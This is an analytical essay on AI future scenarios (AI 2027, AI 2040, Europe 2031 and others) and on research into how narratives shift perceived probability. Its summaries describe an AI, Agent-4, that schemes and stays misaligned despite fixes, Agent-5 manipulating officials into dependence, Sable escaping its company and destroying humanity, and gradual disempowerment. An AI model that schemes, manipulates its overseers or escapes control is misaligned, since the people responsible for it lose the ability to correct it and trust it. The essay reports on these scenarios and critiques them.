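The dates allow readers to check the story against events, and their spacing also conveys acceleration. Five entries cover the year and a half to the end of 2026. After that, every month has its own entry, so more and more happens in less and less time. Small charts in the margin track the state of the world as the story goes on. One of the main running numbers is how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms, the methods for training and running AI, than it would without AI's help:

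| Entry | OpenBrain's newest agent | Speed of progress in algorithms | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | OpenBrain releases it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | OpenBrain keeps it secret |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | OpenBrain keeps it secret |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 times | Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version released in July |
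| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 times | Nothing until the leak in October |

The "50 times" figure for September refers to the speed of algorithmic progress, not of AI progress as a whole. According to the authors' note, about half of past progress came from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power, so making algorithmic progress four times faster only about doubles the total speed. By the same reasoning, the total speedup in September would be nearer 25 times than 50.

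A second problem is that well-supported numbers look the same as invented ones. In *AI 2027*, the figure for the computing power needed to train Agent-1 comes from a detailed supplement, but OpenBrain's public approval rating in July 2027 (25% in favour, 60% against and 15% unsure) can hardly be more than a guess. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, also by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation, acknowledges that a scenario does not show which parts its authors are confident about. It points out that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Footnotes and supplements help only the readers who open them.

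### Inside the laboratory

A short passage set in June 2027 describes AI progress without statistics. OpenBrain's researchers go to bed and "wake up to another week worth of progress made mostly by the AIs". When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researchers work longer and longer hours, knowing that these are the last months in which their labour will matter.

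Everybody knows how long a night's sleep is, so the speed is easier to feel here than in the margin charts. The image also roughly matches the charts. A week of progress every 24 hours would be a sevenfold speed-up, and a week of progress in eight hours of sleep would be a 21-fold one. Both lie between the charts' fourfold for March and 25-fold for August. The detail about the rejected experiment conveys what it is like for experts to find that they are no longer useful, which a growth rate cannot do.

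*AI 2027* invents OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, but uses the real names of Nvidia, TSMC and the *New York Times*. The authors say they did not want to single out one company. The invented names let readers consider the argument without first deciding whether they trust OpenAI or Anthropic. They also make the forecast harder to score, because someone has to decide which real company to compare with OpenBrain.

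The reader sees far more than the public in the story does. In May 2027 most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of AI, partly because they cannot use the newest systems and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, everyone can tell that something big is happening, but they disagree about what it is. They learn about Agent-4 only from the leak in October. By then, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

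A company that uses its best AI for research has reasons to keep it secret, so the public would plausibly judge AI by older and weaker systems. AI Futures Project adds a version of the shifting baseline in a note. The chatbots of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012, and so would the agents of 2026 in 2022, yet people keep treating the next step as fantasy.

But the gap also puts readers on the side of the insiders. The sceptics who appear in July are "still pointing out the things Agent-3-mini can't do", and the reader already knows that OpenBrain has something better. Readers may come to see every real-world sceptic as someone who hasn't caught up, even one with good evidence that progress is slowing.

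The narrator also removes doubt about whether Agent-4 is misaligned by telling readers what nobody at the company knows. After the vote, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes to Agent-4, and the next paragraph begins, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work." In a footnote, AI 2027 says it is quite plausible that the company would never catch such an AI scheming. People living through these events would have ambiguous test results and colleagues who disagreed about them, so the story gives a better idea of what misalignment could lead to than of how hard it would be to recognise.

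The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and the close vote and second ending suggest that the future depends on choices. However, the story splits only in October 2027, after AI has begun to outdo human researchers. The two endings therefore show what might follow from different decisions about very powerful AI, but neither covers the possibility that nobody has built it by then.

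### A forecast or a day in a life

At the workshop that led to the 2021 story, Kokotajlo noticed that people understood the task in two ways. Some, like him, wrote a timeline that began in the present. Others invented a character and described one day in her life in, say, 2035, including a conversation with her AI husband. He thinks the second kind is risky to learn from, because most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point rather than to represent reality correctly.

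Readers also learn different things about change from the two forms. The woman with the AI husband has presumably got used to him. Her story can show how odd things become normal, which forecasts tend to leave out, but all the change has happened before it begins. A dated forecast shows how one development leads to another, but its characters are mostly offices and organisations. The main human figures in *AI 2027* are "the President" and "the CEO", and it doesn't show anyone's daily life.

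*Europe 2031*, by eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, combines the two. Pearl (2026) describes it unsympathetically in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. The story opens with a woman called Caroline splashing water on her face in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking. She fails to persuade Europe to act on AI, quits her job and ends up depending on a rich friend for money. Meanwhile, hackers using AI overwhelm Europe's defences, and the United States and China shut the continent out of the AI race. Caroline's mother also dies, which makes the story sadder but adds no information about European technology policy. Towards the end, *Europe 2031* states that Europe could still have changed course in 2026. This message to present-day readers puts the work closer to fiction written to argue a point.

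Pearl, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, says that speculative writers always start from a catastrophe and work backwards. If *AI 2027* describes its method accurately, its first ending was not written that way. He has a stronger point about readers. He told his own readers not to base decisions on his scenarios, and some still asked him for advice.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a story to illustrate an argument made elsewhere in the book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) summarises the book's thesis, which is that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques leads to human extinction. In the middle chapters, an AI called Sable escapes from a fictional company and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident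 about the ending but not about the route, much as one can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Errors in the story's details would therefore count for little against them, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues offered their details as a forecast and can lose credit for each one that turns out wrong.

### From prediction to recommendation

On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a sequel to *AI 2027* by six authors, four of whom had also worked on the original. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The story again goes year by year, with more than a dozen supplements. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions, while all other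 countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The American part is thus a proposal and the rest is a prediction, so a reader may like the proposal and still doubt that China would agree to it.

*AI 2027* insisted that it did not mix prediction with recommendation. The sequel mixes them because writing a plan as a story can expose gaps in it. In drafting the sequel, the writers wanted the two countries in the story to agree on a pause before AI became superhuman at programming. They then realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, since much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. They treat a plausible story as a minimum standard for a policy, like the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid, and not as proof that the policy is good.

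Some details serve the storytelling. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after 2040's other events "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them until 2100. The date in the title is therefore less meaningful than it looks. The team also moved a discussion of who would get which galaxies to an epilogue because it feared this would put off policymakers in Washington.

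*AI 2040* also describes several rival plans. In the online discussion of the paper, Kokotajlo says that he gave these less detail than the main plan and ended them without a definite outcome. This makes the plans hard to compare, because readers can see how the main one is supposed to end but have to imagine how the others would.

### Several futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The think tank used morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties and the forms each could take, then choosing combinations that fit together. The two most important uncertainties were whether AI progress would be fast or gradual, and whether one organisation would dominate or many would compete.

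Each of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts with its assumptions. In the first, "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose interest. In one ending, AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. In the other, a last attempt at a breakthrough succeeds, a rival gives away a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards and cause chaos.

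A reader who rejects the assumptions can stop there, and one who reads both endings learns that slower progress is not automatically safe. *AI 2027* does not offer this choice about the speed of progress. But ten endings are harder to remember than one, and unless readers have some idea of how likely each is, they can pick the one they prefer. Scenario sets like this one are more useful to a ministry that wants to test a policy against many futures than to a member of the public who wants to know what is probably coming.

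### A century in a decade

A writer can also convey speed in a single sentence by comparing the future with the past. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted a century of technological progress in a decade, mainly in biology and medicine. At that rate, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of change, and a child who started school at six and left at 18 would see 120 years of it. *AI 2027* describes a greater speedup, in which the copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people by September 2027, so for them "a year passes every week".

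In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban imagined bringing someone from 1750 to the present, where the visitor might die of shock at cars, phones and the internet. If the visitor then wanted to shock someone from an earlier age as badly by bringing them to 1750, a person from 1500 would not be surprised enough. Urban suggested going back to about 12,000 BC, before farming. In his view, as much change had happened in the last three centuries or less as in the well over 10,000 years before them.

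Urban's time traveller is an effective way to undo a shifting baseline, because the traveller has had no time to get used to the changes. For the same reason, the example shows little about how change feels to people who live through it. Nobody alive in 1750 had to adapt to everything that came later, and each generation started from what its parents had left. Urban's argument about AI also depends on the claim that a similar amount of change could soon fit into one lifetime, and the time traveller is not evidence for that.

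Comparisons of this sort also treat progress as one quantity, although some things cannot speed up much. Pregnancy still takes nine months, and children do not learn to read faster when batteries improve. Kokotajlo made a similar point in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, he expects society to change faster than it does now, but not to make centuries of progress in a year, because people would still think at their usual speed. Even so, the "slowdown" in *AI 2040* would be very fast by past standards. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

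### Why gradual loss of control is hard to narrate

In *AI 2027*, an AI system plots against people, and they lose control of it within months. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such plot. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, governments and companies will need people less, and people will be less able to insist on their interests. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, companies that depend less on human workers may lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Humanity might eventually lose its power over the future permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone were still alive.

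A gradual loss of human control is much harder to turn into a story. *AI 2027* has a villain, a theft, a leak and a vote. A gradual version might describe a ministry that starts using AI to draft its budget and, a few years later, a minister who no longer changes the drafts. Each decision would be sensible, because the drafts were better than what people had produced before. No single decision would be the mistake, so the author would have no obvious place to start a second ending.

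Scenarios that cover more years are also harder to write. In 2021 Kokotajlo quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to describe the world in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not write even one consistent version "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff", meaning a very rapid rise to superintelligence. A writer can leave most of the world unchanged in a two-year story, but over 30 years the economy, politics, families and other technologies would all change and affect each other, and every year would add more guesses.

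Even stories about slow change tend to include a dramatic event. "Plateau" is about AI progress stalling, yet both its endings depend on the result of one enormous training run. *AI 2027* includes a quieter loss of power that begins in late 2027, as officials come to rely so heavily on Agent-5's advice that they would feel helpless without it. But this takes only a few months, and Agent-5 is deliberately manipulating them.

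The last entry of *What 2026 looks like* may be the best attempt to show a change that most people living through it do not notice. In Kokotajlo's version of 2026, AI-driven propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into four territories with different approved opinions. Nobody planned this, and most people are unaware of it because they do not see the limits on what they may say unless they push against them. Kokotajlo makes the change visible through people who remember 2021 as a golden age. This method works for a story that covers a few years, but over several decades fewer and fewer people would remember the earlier period.

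Writers could also use yes-or-no events, such as whether the lake froze. A story might mention the last national budget written by a person, or the first year in which most tax came from AI companies. This would give readers something definite to notice, but they might also conclude that people lost control in that year, when the process had started long before. Takeovers are easier to write about than a gradual loss of control, so there will probably be more stories about them, regardless of which is the greater danger.

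## How a story changes what seems likely

People may think the events in a scenario such as *AI 2027* are more likely after reading it. Some will have learned relevant facts, such as how quickly AI test scores have been rising. But psychologists have found that a story can also make an event seem more likely without giving any evidence for it. Most of their experiments concern crimes, elections, illnesses and floods, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

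### Absorption in a story

The best-known explanation is narrative transportation, in which readers become so absorbed in a story that they lose track of their surroundings and of facts that contradict the story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) argued that absorbed readers adopt a story's beliefs largely because they stop arguing with it.

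In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page story, adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then estimated how often such stabbings happen and answered questions about how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.35 against the other half's 10.26 on a measure that combined two questions with eight options each. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping, so the researchers asked another 50 students about their beliefs several weeks before they read it. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

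Another 69 students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The less absorbed half circled more than ten passages on average, and the more absorbed half about four. This fits the idea that absorbed readers stop arguing, although noticing such passages may also have made it harder to become absorbed.

To show that absorption changes beliefs, the researchers had to control how absorbed readers were. They asked some students to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old, but several got caught up in the murder story and forgot to look. The method worked in a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a milder story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice. Students who looked for hard words were less absorbed than normal readers and agreed less with the story's lessons about loyalty. Their agreement averaged 4.65 out of 7, compared with 4.86 for normal readers and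 4.50 for students who had not read the story. Those who looked for hard words also remembered the story slightly less well, and the result was weaker after adjusting for this. Most of the lessons were about values, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that absorption makes events seem more likely.

Calling the story fiction made little difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards. In one experiment, some students read that the murder had happened in a doctor's dream, and the story affected them about as much as a newspaper report did. Many forgot the label, but it still made no difference in the fourth experiment, where students had to confirm the label before they started. A note at the start of a scenario saying that it is only an illustration may therefore do little to limit the scenario's effect.

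Later research confirms that stories change beliefs. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined results from 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments with films, television and radio. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile. Across all outcomes, not only beliefs, effects were about a third as large in field experiments as in laboratories, and the field average was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

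A story does not seem to change beliefs more than a plain message with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.008 standard deviations, though from few studies and with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that stories had a small advantage in changing attitudes and intentions that lasted for weeks, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs. The meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics changed beliefs more than stories did in health campaigns.

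People are probably more likely to choose to read a story than a dull report, but these comparisons leave out that advantage because everyone in an experiment reads what they are given. Stories might also make an issue more salient, but Rahmani and colleagues found only four experiments that measured this, and the combined result was inconclusive.

### Imagining an event

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without a well-told story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic,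 the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Imagining success may therefore change some forecasts about a season but not others.

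Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended this in 1982 to events in people's own lives. People who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, believed more strongly afterwards that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

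The effect can reverse when an event is hard to imagine. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment they first published in 1985, in which students read about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard to picture.

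Schwarz (2005) describes a similar effect with heart disease. Among people with no family history of it, those asked to list eight things they did that raised their risk could feel safer than those asked to list three. Eight examples are hard to find, and people took the difficulty as a sign that they were not doing much wrong. People with a family history had more reason to think carefully, and they paid attention to the examples instead.

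Asking people to picture an AI catastrophe for themselves could therefore reassure them, because most would struggle to work out how it might happen. A written scenario removes that difficulty by describing the steps. A slow loss of control is also harder to picture than a sudden takeover by a scheming AI, so it will tend to seem less likely, whatever the real odds.

Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event when it fits what they know about their own lives. A vivid story about superintelligence might therefore do little to change the expectations of someone who cannot connect it with anything they know.

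### Why added detail can make a story more convincing

Two things can never be more probable together than either one is alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, though they can't be. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Their most famous example is Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of 142 students thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Without the description of Linda, almost everyone answered correctly.

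Adding a cause or motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it was. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did, even though this version excludes murders committed for any other reason and so can't be more likely.

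Professional forecasters were susceptible too. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average of 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other gave an average of 0.47% for the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Students similarly gave 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

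Critics have objected that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, so someone who picks the better story may not be making a mistake. This could explain some answers about Linda, but it doesn't explain how people bet. Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red or on the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, yet more than 60% chose it, whether or not real money was at stake.

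A better objection applies to the forecasters. Each saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The mention of Poland may have reminded some of them of a way a diplomatic break could happen, which would be a good reason to raise an estimate. In that case, the group that had not thought of Poland made the error. But martial law in Poland had been in the news since December 1981, so most professional analysts should not have needed the reminder.

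Small doubts about each step of a long scenario compound, as they do across the 15 entries of *AI 2027*. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing may not notice this.

| Number of steps | Each step 80% likely | Each step 90% likely | Each step 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
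| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

These figures give the probability of the whole story, not of its ending. Suppose the ten steps lead to a disaster, and that if any of them fails there is a 20% chance of disaster by some other route. The probability of disaster is then 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48%. Showing that a scenario is unlikely in its details is therefore rather weak evidence that the danger it describes is unlikely.

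Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also make an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him roughly even odds of surviving each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his odds of surviving the fourth should rise. Similarly, in AI scenarios, if AI proves able to automate programming, that is evidence that it can automate other research too.

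### Listing the possibilities

A story becomes less likely with each added step because all the steps have to happen, whereas an outcome that can be reached in several ways needs only one of them. Listing those ways usually raises people's estimates of the outcome's probability, even though the real probability stays the same.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

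P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative. Suppose "an AI disaster" has a support of 2 and "no AI disaster" a support of 8, which gives a judged probability of 2/10, or 20%. If the disaster is then split into a cyberattack, an engineered disease and a loss of control, and each brings to mind evidence with a support of 1, the total support rises to 3 and the probability to 3/11, or 27%. Splitting the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of ways things could go well raised its support from 8 to 12, the probability of disaster would fall from 20% to 2/14, or 14%. A writer can push the estimate up or down by choosing which side to describe in detail.

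Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about causes of death in the United States. On average, students estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32% for the whole category, while the separate estimates for accidents, murders and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

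Listing the component causes raised students' estimates of both natural and unnatural deaths. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the list made students more accurate about natural deaths, which they had underestimated, and less accurate about unnatural deaths, which they had already overestimated.

The effect also depends on which examples are listed. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing typical examples often made no difference to how likely people judged the category as a whole, and that listing unusual ones could lower their estimate. People who read about unlikely kinds of disaster may conclude that disaster is unlikely, perhaps because the examples distract them from more obvious kinds. A campaigner with one strong argument and five weak ones may do better to use only the strong one.

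Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades testing experts' political forecasts, found a similar effect in scenario exercises, which he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts imagined different futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and considered in some detail how each could come about. They then gave the futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Only one of the futures could happen, so at least some of the estimates must have been too high.

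Tetlock's more open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, usually forecast better. But they inflated their estimates more in these exercises, perhaps because they could find something convincing in almost every future. Being willing to consider many scenarios therefore doesn't protect against this mistake, and may make it worse.

### The argument that scenarios mislead

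Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a lesson from the Istanbul experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that a story is not evidence about the future, because its author decided what would happen. Many people start from *The Terminator* when they think about AI, though hardly anyone would cite it as proof. They have picked one possibility out of an enormous number before looking at any evidence. Even those who reject it may spend their time on how the real future would differ from the film.

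The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem in 2002, which he called "good-story bias". If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such a film would be dull, but that outcome may be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.

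Bostrom offered this as a reason to distrust one's intuitions, but he did not measure the bias. The experiments on motives and causes support part of his argument by showing that a better story can seem more probable, but not that years of watching films have distorted what people believe about AI.

Yudkowsky's argument is strong against films but weaker against scenario forecasts, because a screenwriter picks the events that make the best film, while a forecaster claims to pick the most likely ones. A well-informed forecaster's choice is some evidence about the future, like any other expert opinion. But the plot adds nothing to that evidence, and a reader who raises their estimate because the villain was frightening has made the mistake Yudkowsky describes. He evidently does not think all stories mislead, since he later used one to illustrate the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone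 Dies*.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves objected that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps. They compared a plan's success with its failure. Success is easy to narrate because each step leads to the next. A careful plan can fail in many ways, but each is unlikely, so no single story of failure will seem very convincing even if failure is just as probable overall.

### The argument in favour

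Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but a poor way to estimate its probability.

A forecast that is more likely to be right can be less useful. "Inflation will be between 3% and 12%" is a safer prediction than "between 6% and 9%", but it helps a business less. Similarly, "AI will cause serious disruption" can fit almost any future. A story with dates commits its author to particular claims. Critics could tell that Kokotajlo's 2021 story was better on technology than on society only because it was specific.

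Detail also lets readers object to a particular step. Someone who doubts that China could steal an advanced model can challenge that step, and the author has to defend it or change the story. This works for critics who read closely, but it may not work for ordinary readers, who may check less the more a story absorbs them. The students who were most absorbed in Green and Brock's murder story found the fewest false notes.

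The most persuasive defence of using stories is that people underrate what they have not thought of. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final category for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures in that category. Others saw a version without several major causes, such as faults in the ignition system. They should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but put only 14% there. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

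A person who has never considered how AI could cause a catastrophe may think one unlikely because they can imagine few ways it could happen. A good story can add to those. Tetlock found a comparable benefit when experts imagined how past events could have turned out differently, which made them less inclined to believe that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

### When a story makes people more accurate

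The devices described above raise people's estimates whether those were too low or too high, so their effect on accuracy depends on where people start. Suppose the true probability of an event is 10%, and a scenario triples people's estimates, which is roughly what the mention of Poland did in Istanbul. Someone who started at 2% moves to 6%, which is closer to the truth, but someone who started at 10% moves from the correct estimate to 30%. Both may feel that the story improved their understanding.

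Whether a story about AI makes people's forecasts more accurate depends on what they are forecasting. In recent years, both experts and the public have mostly underestimated AI test scores, so a story about rapid progress would probably have improved most people's forecasts of them. The same story could have made their forecasts of social change worse, because society has changed more slowly than many scenarios suggested. Nobody knows whether the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction are too high or too low, so a rise in those estimates after reading a story shows only that the story was persuasive.

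Readers can still ask what changed their minds. A scenario might introduce a mechanism they had not considered, such as a company using its best AI to develop the next one instead of selling it. They can look for evidence that companies do this, and that evidence does not depend on the story. If they cannot name a new mechanism, the change probably came from vividness or suspense, and they have good reason to return to their earlier estimate.

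### Several scenarios and stated odds

Reading more than one scenario can make people less biased towards any one of them. In three experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain how an event might turn out and then judge how likely various outcomes were. People who explained one outcome came to favour it, while those who explained two were less biased, provided that the alternative was plausible, even if it was not the opposite of the first. Pairing a story about an AI takeover with one in which progress stalls or people misuse AI might therefore reduce bias more than pairing it with an unlikely utopia.

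Tetlock's results suggest that presenting contrasting scenarios is not enough, because people can find every scenario convincing and overestimate them all. A simple remedy is to have readers divide 100% among the possible futures, so that raising one estimate means lowering another. The estimates may still be wrong, and if every scenario on the list is dramatic, readers may still give an uneventful future too small a share.

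Asking about numbers of cases instead of percentages can also prevent some errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, yet 65% of students made it larger. When the researchers instead asked "how many of the 100 participants", only 25% made this error. That fell to 11% when students also estimated the number of men over 55 before giving the combined figure.

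A scenario writer could borrow this wording and ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures. In how many does AI escape human control by 2035? In how many of those does a foreign government steal a model first? Readers would see that the second group is part of the first. The method is less natural here than in a health survey, because possible futures cannot actually be counted.

Such wording may also make rare events seem more likely. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which people acted as jurors in a murder case with a DNA match. They gave more weight to the claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Similarly, "one future in 100" may be harder to dismiss than "a 1% chance", although the two mean the same. This would help readers who treat 1% as zero but mislead those already preoccupied with the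 risk.

None of these studies attached odds to a long AI scenario and then checked how accurate readers' forecasts were, so the best format is still unknown. Writers who do give odds should include a probability for futures that none of their stories describe. The car experiment suggests that readers who estimate it themselves will make it much too small.

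## What earlier disaster stories did to public opinion

Most of the experiments on stories used students and short texts. A few disaster films have reached millions of people, and researchers who knew the release dates in advance could survey audiences before and after. These surveys are less controlled than experiments because people choose what to watch, but they measure how people respond when a story about a large danger becomes a public event.

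### *The Day After* and nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million. Mental Floss puts it at 100 million and reports that 62% of the televisions in use that night were showing the film.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war was now more on people's minds, but their feelings about it had become more passive. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less keen to. They also had less faith that their own political activity could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear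 activities, especially if they had watched the film.

Polls at the time gave the impression that the film had little effect. Their questions were mainly about government policy, and support hardly changed for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop building weapons. A person can become gloomier about nuclear war without changing their mind about arms control, so a poll on policy alone would miss much of the film's effect.

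Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity and controversy around the film affected them too. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the film's influence, because it reached almost everyone in the country. But other news could also have changed the mood of both groups. Within days of the broadcast, new American nuclear missiles arrived in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

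Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak as evidence that a film can mobilise the public. The survey supports them on salience and intentions, but people who intend to protest may not do so, and those who doubt that their efforts matter are hard to mobilise. Fear of nuclear war also predated the film. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, points out that Americans' expectations of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when it was shown.

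The most important viewer of *The Day After* was probably President Ronald Reagan, who saw it more than a month before the public did. In his diary for 10 October 1983, he wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was much what he already believed. Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Those events included his viewing of the film, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow. The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but it gives little support to the claim that the film changed what he did.

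### *The Day After Tomorrow* and climate change

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, global warming shuts down the ocean current that carries heat across the North Atlantic. Within days, a new ice age covers the northern half of the world. The climate can in fact change abruptly. Scientists could not rule out a shutdown of the current, but those at the National Center for Atmospheric Research called an ice age within days impossible, according to Newswise's *Climate Change*.

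Film-makers have reasons to prefer ice to gradual warming. A film editor quoted in Yale Climate Connections' *Ice-Fi* (2014) said that people fear freezing to death the way they fear sharks, while heat produces "the antithesis of action, dead calm". Writers face the same difficulty when they write about a gradual loss of control over AI.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, saw the film as a natural experiment. He expected it to replace people's picture of slow, steady warming with one of abrupt catastrophe, according to a National Science Foundation grant summary (2004). His team surveyed one national sample of Americans a week before the release and a second sample three weeks after it. The second included extra people who had seen the film, so that the team could compare viewers with non-viewers.

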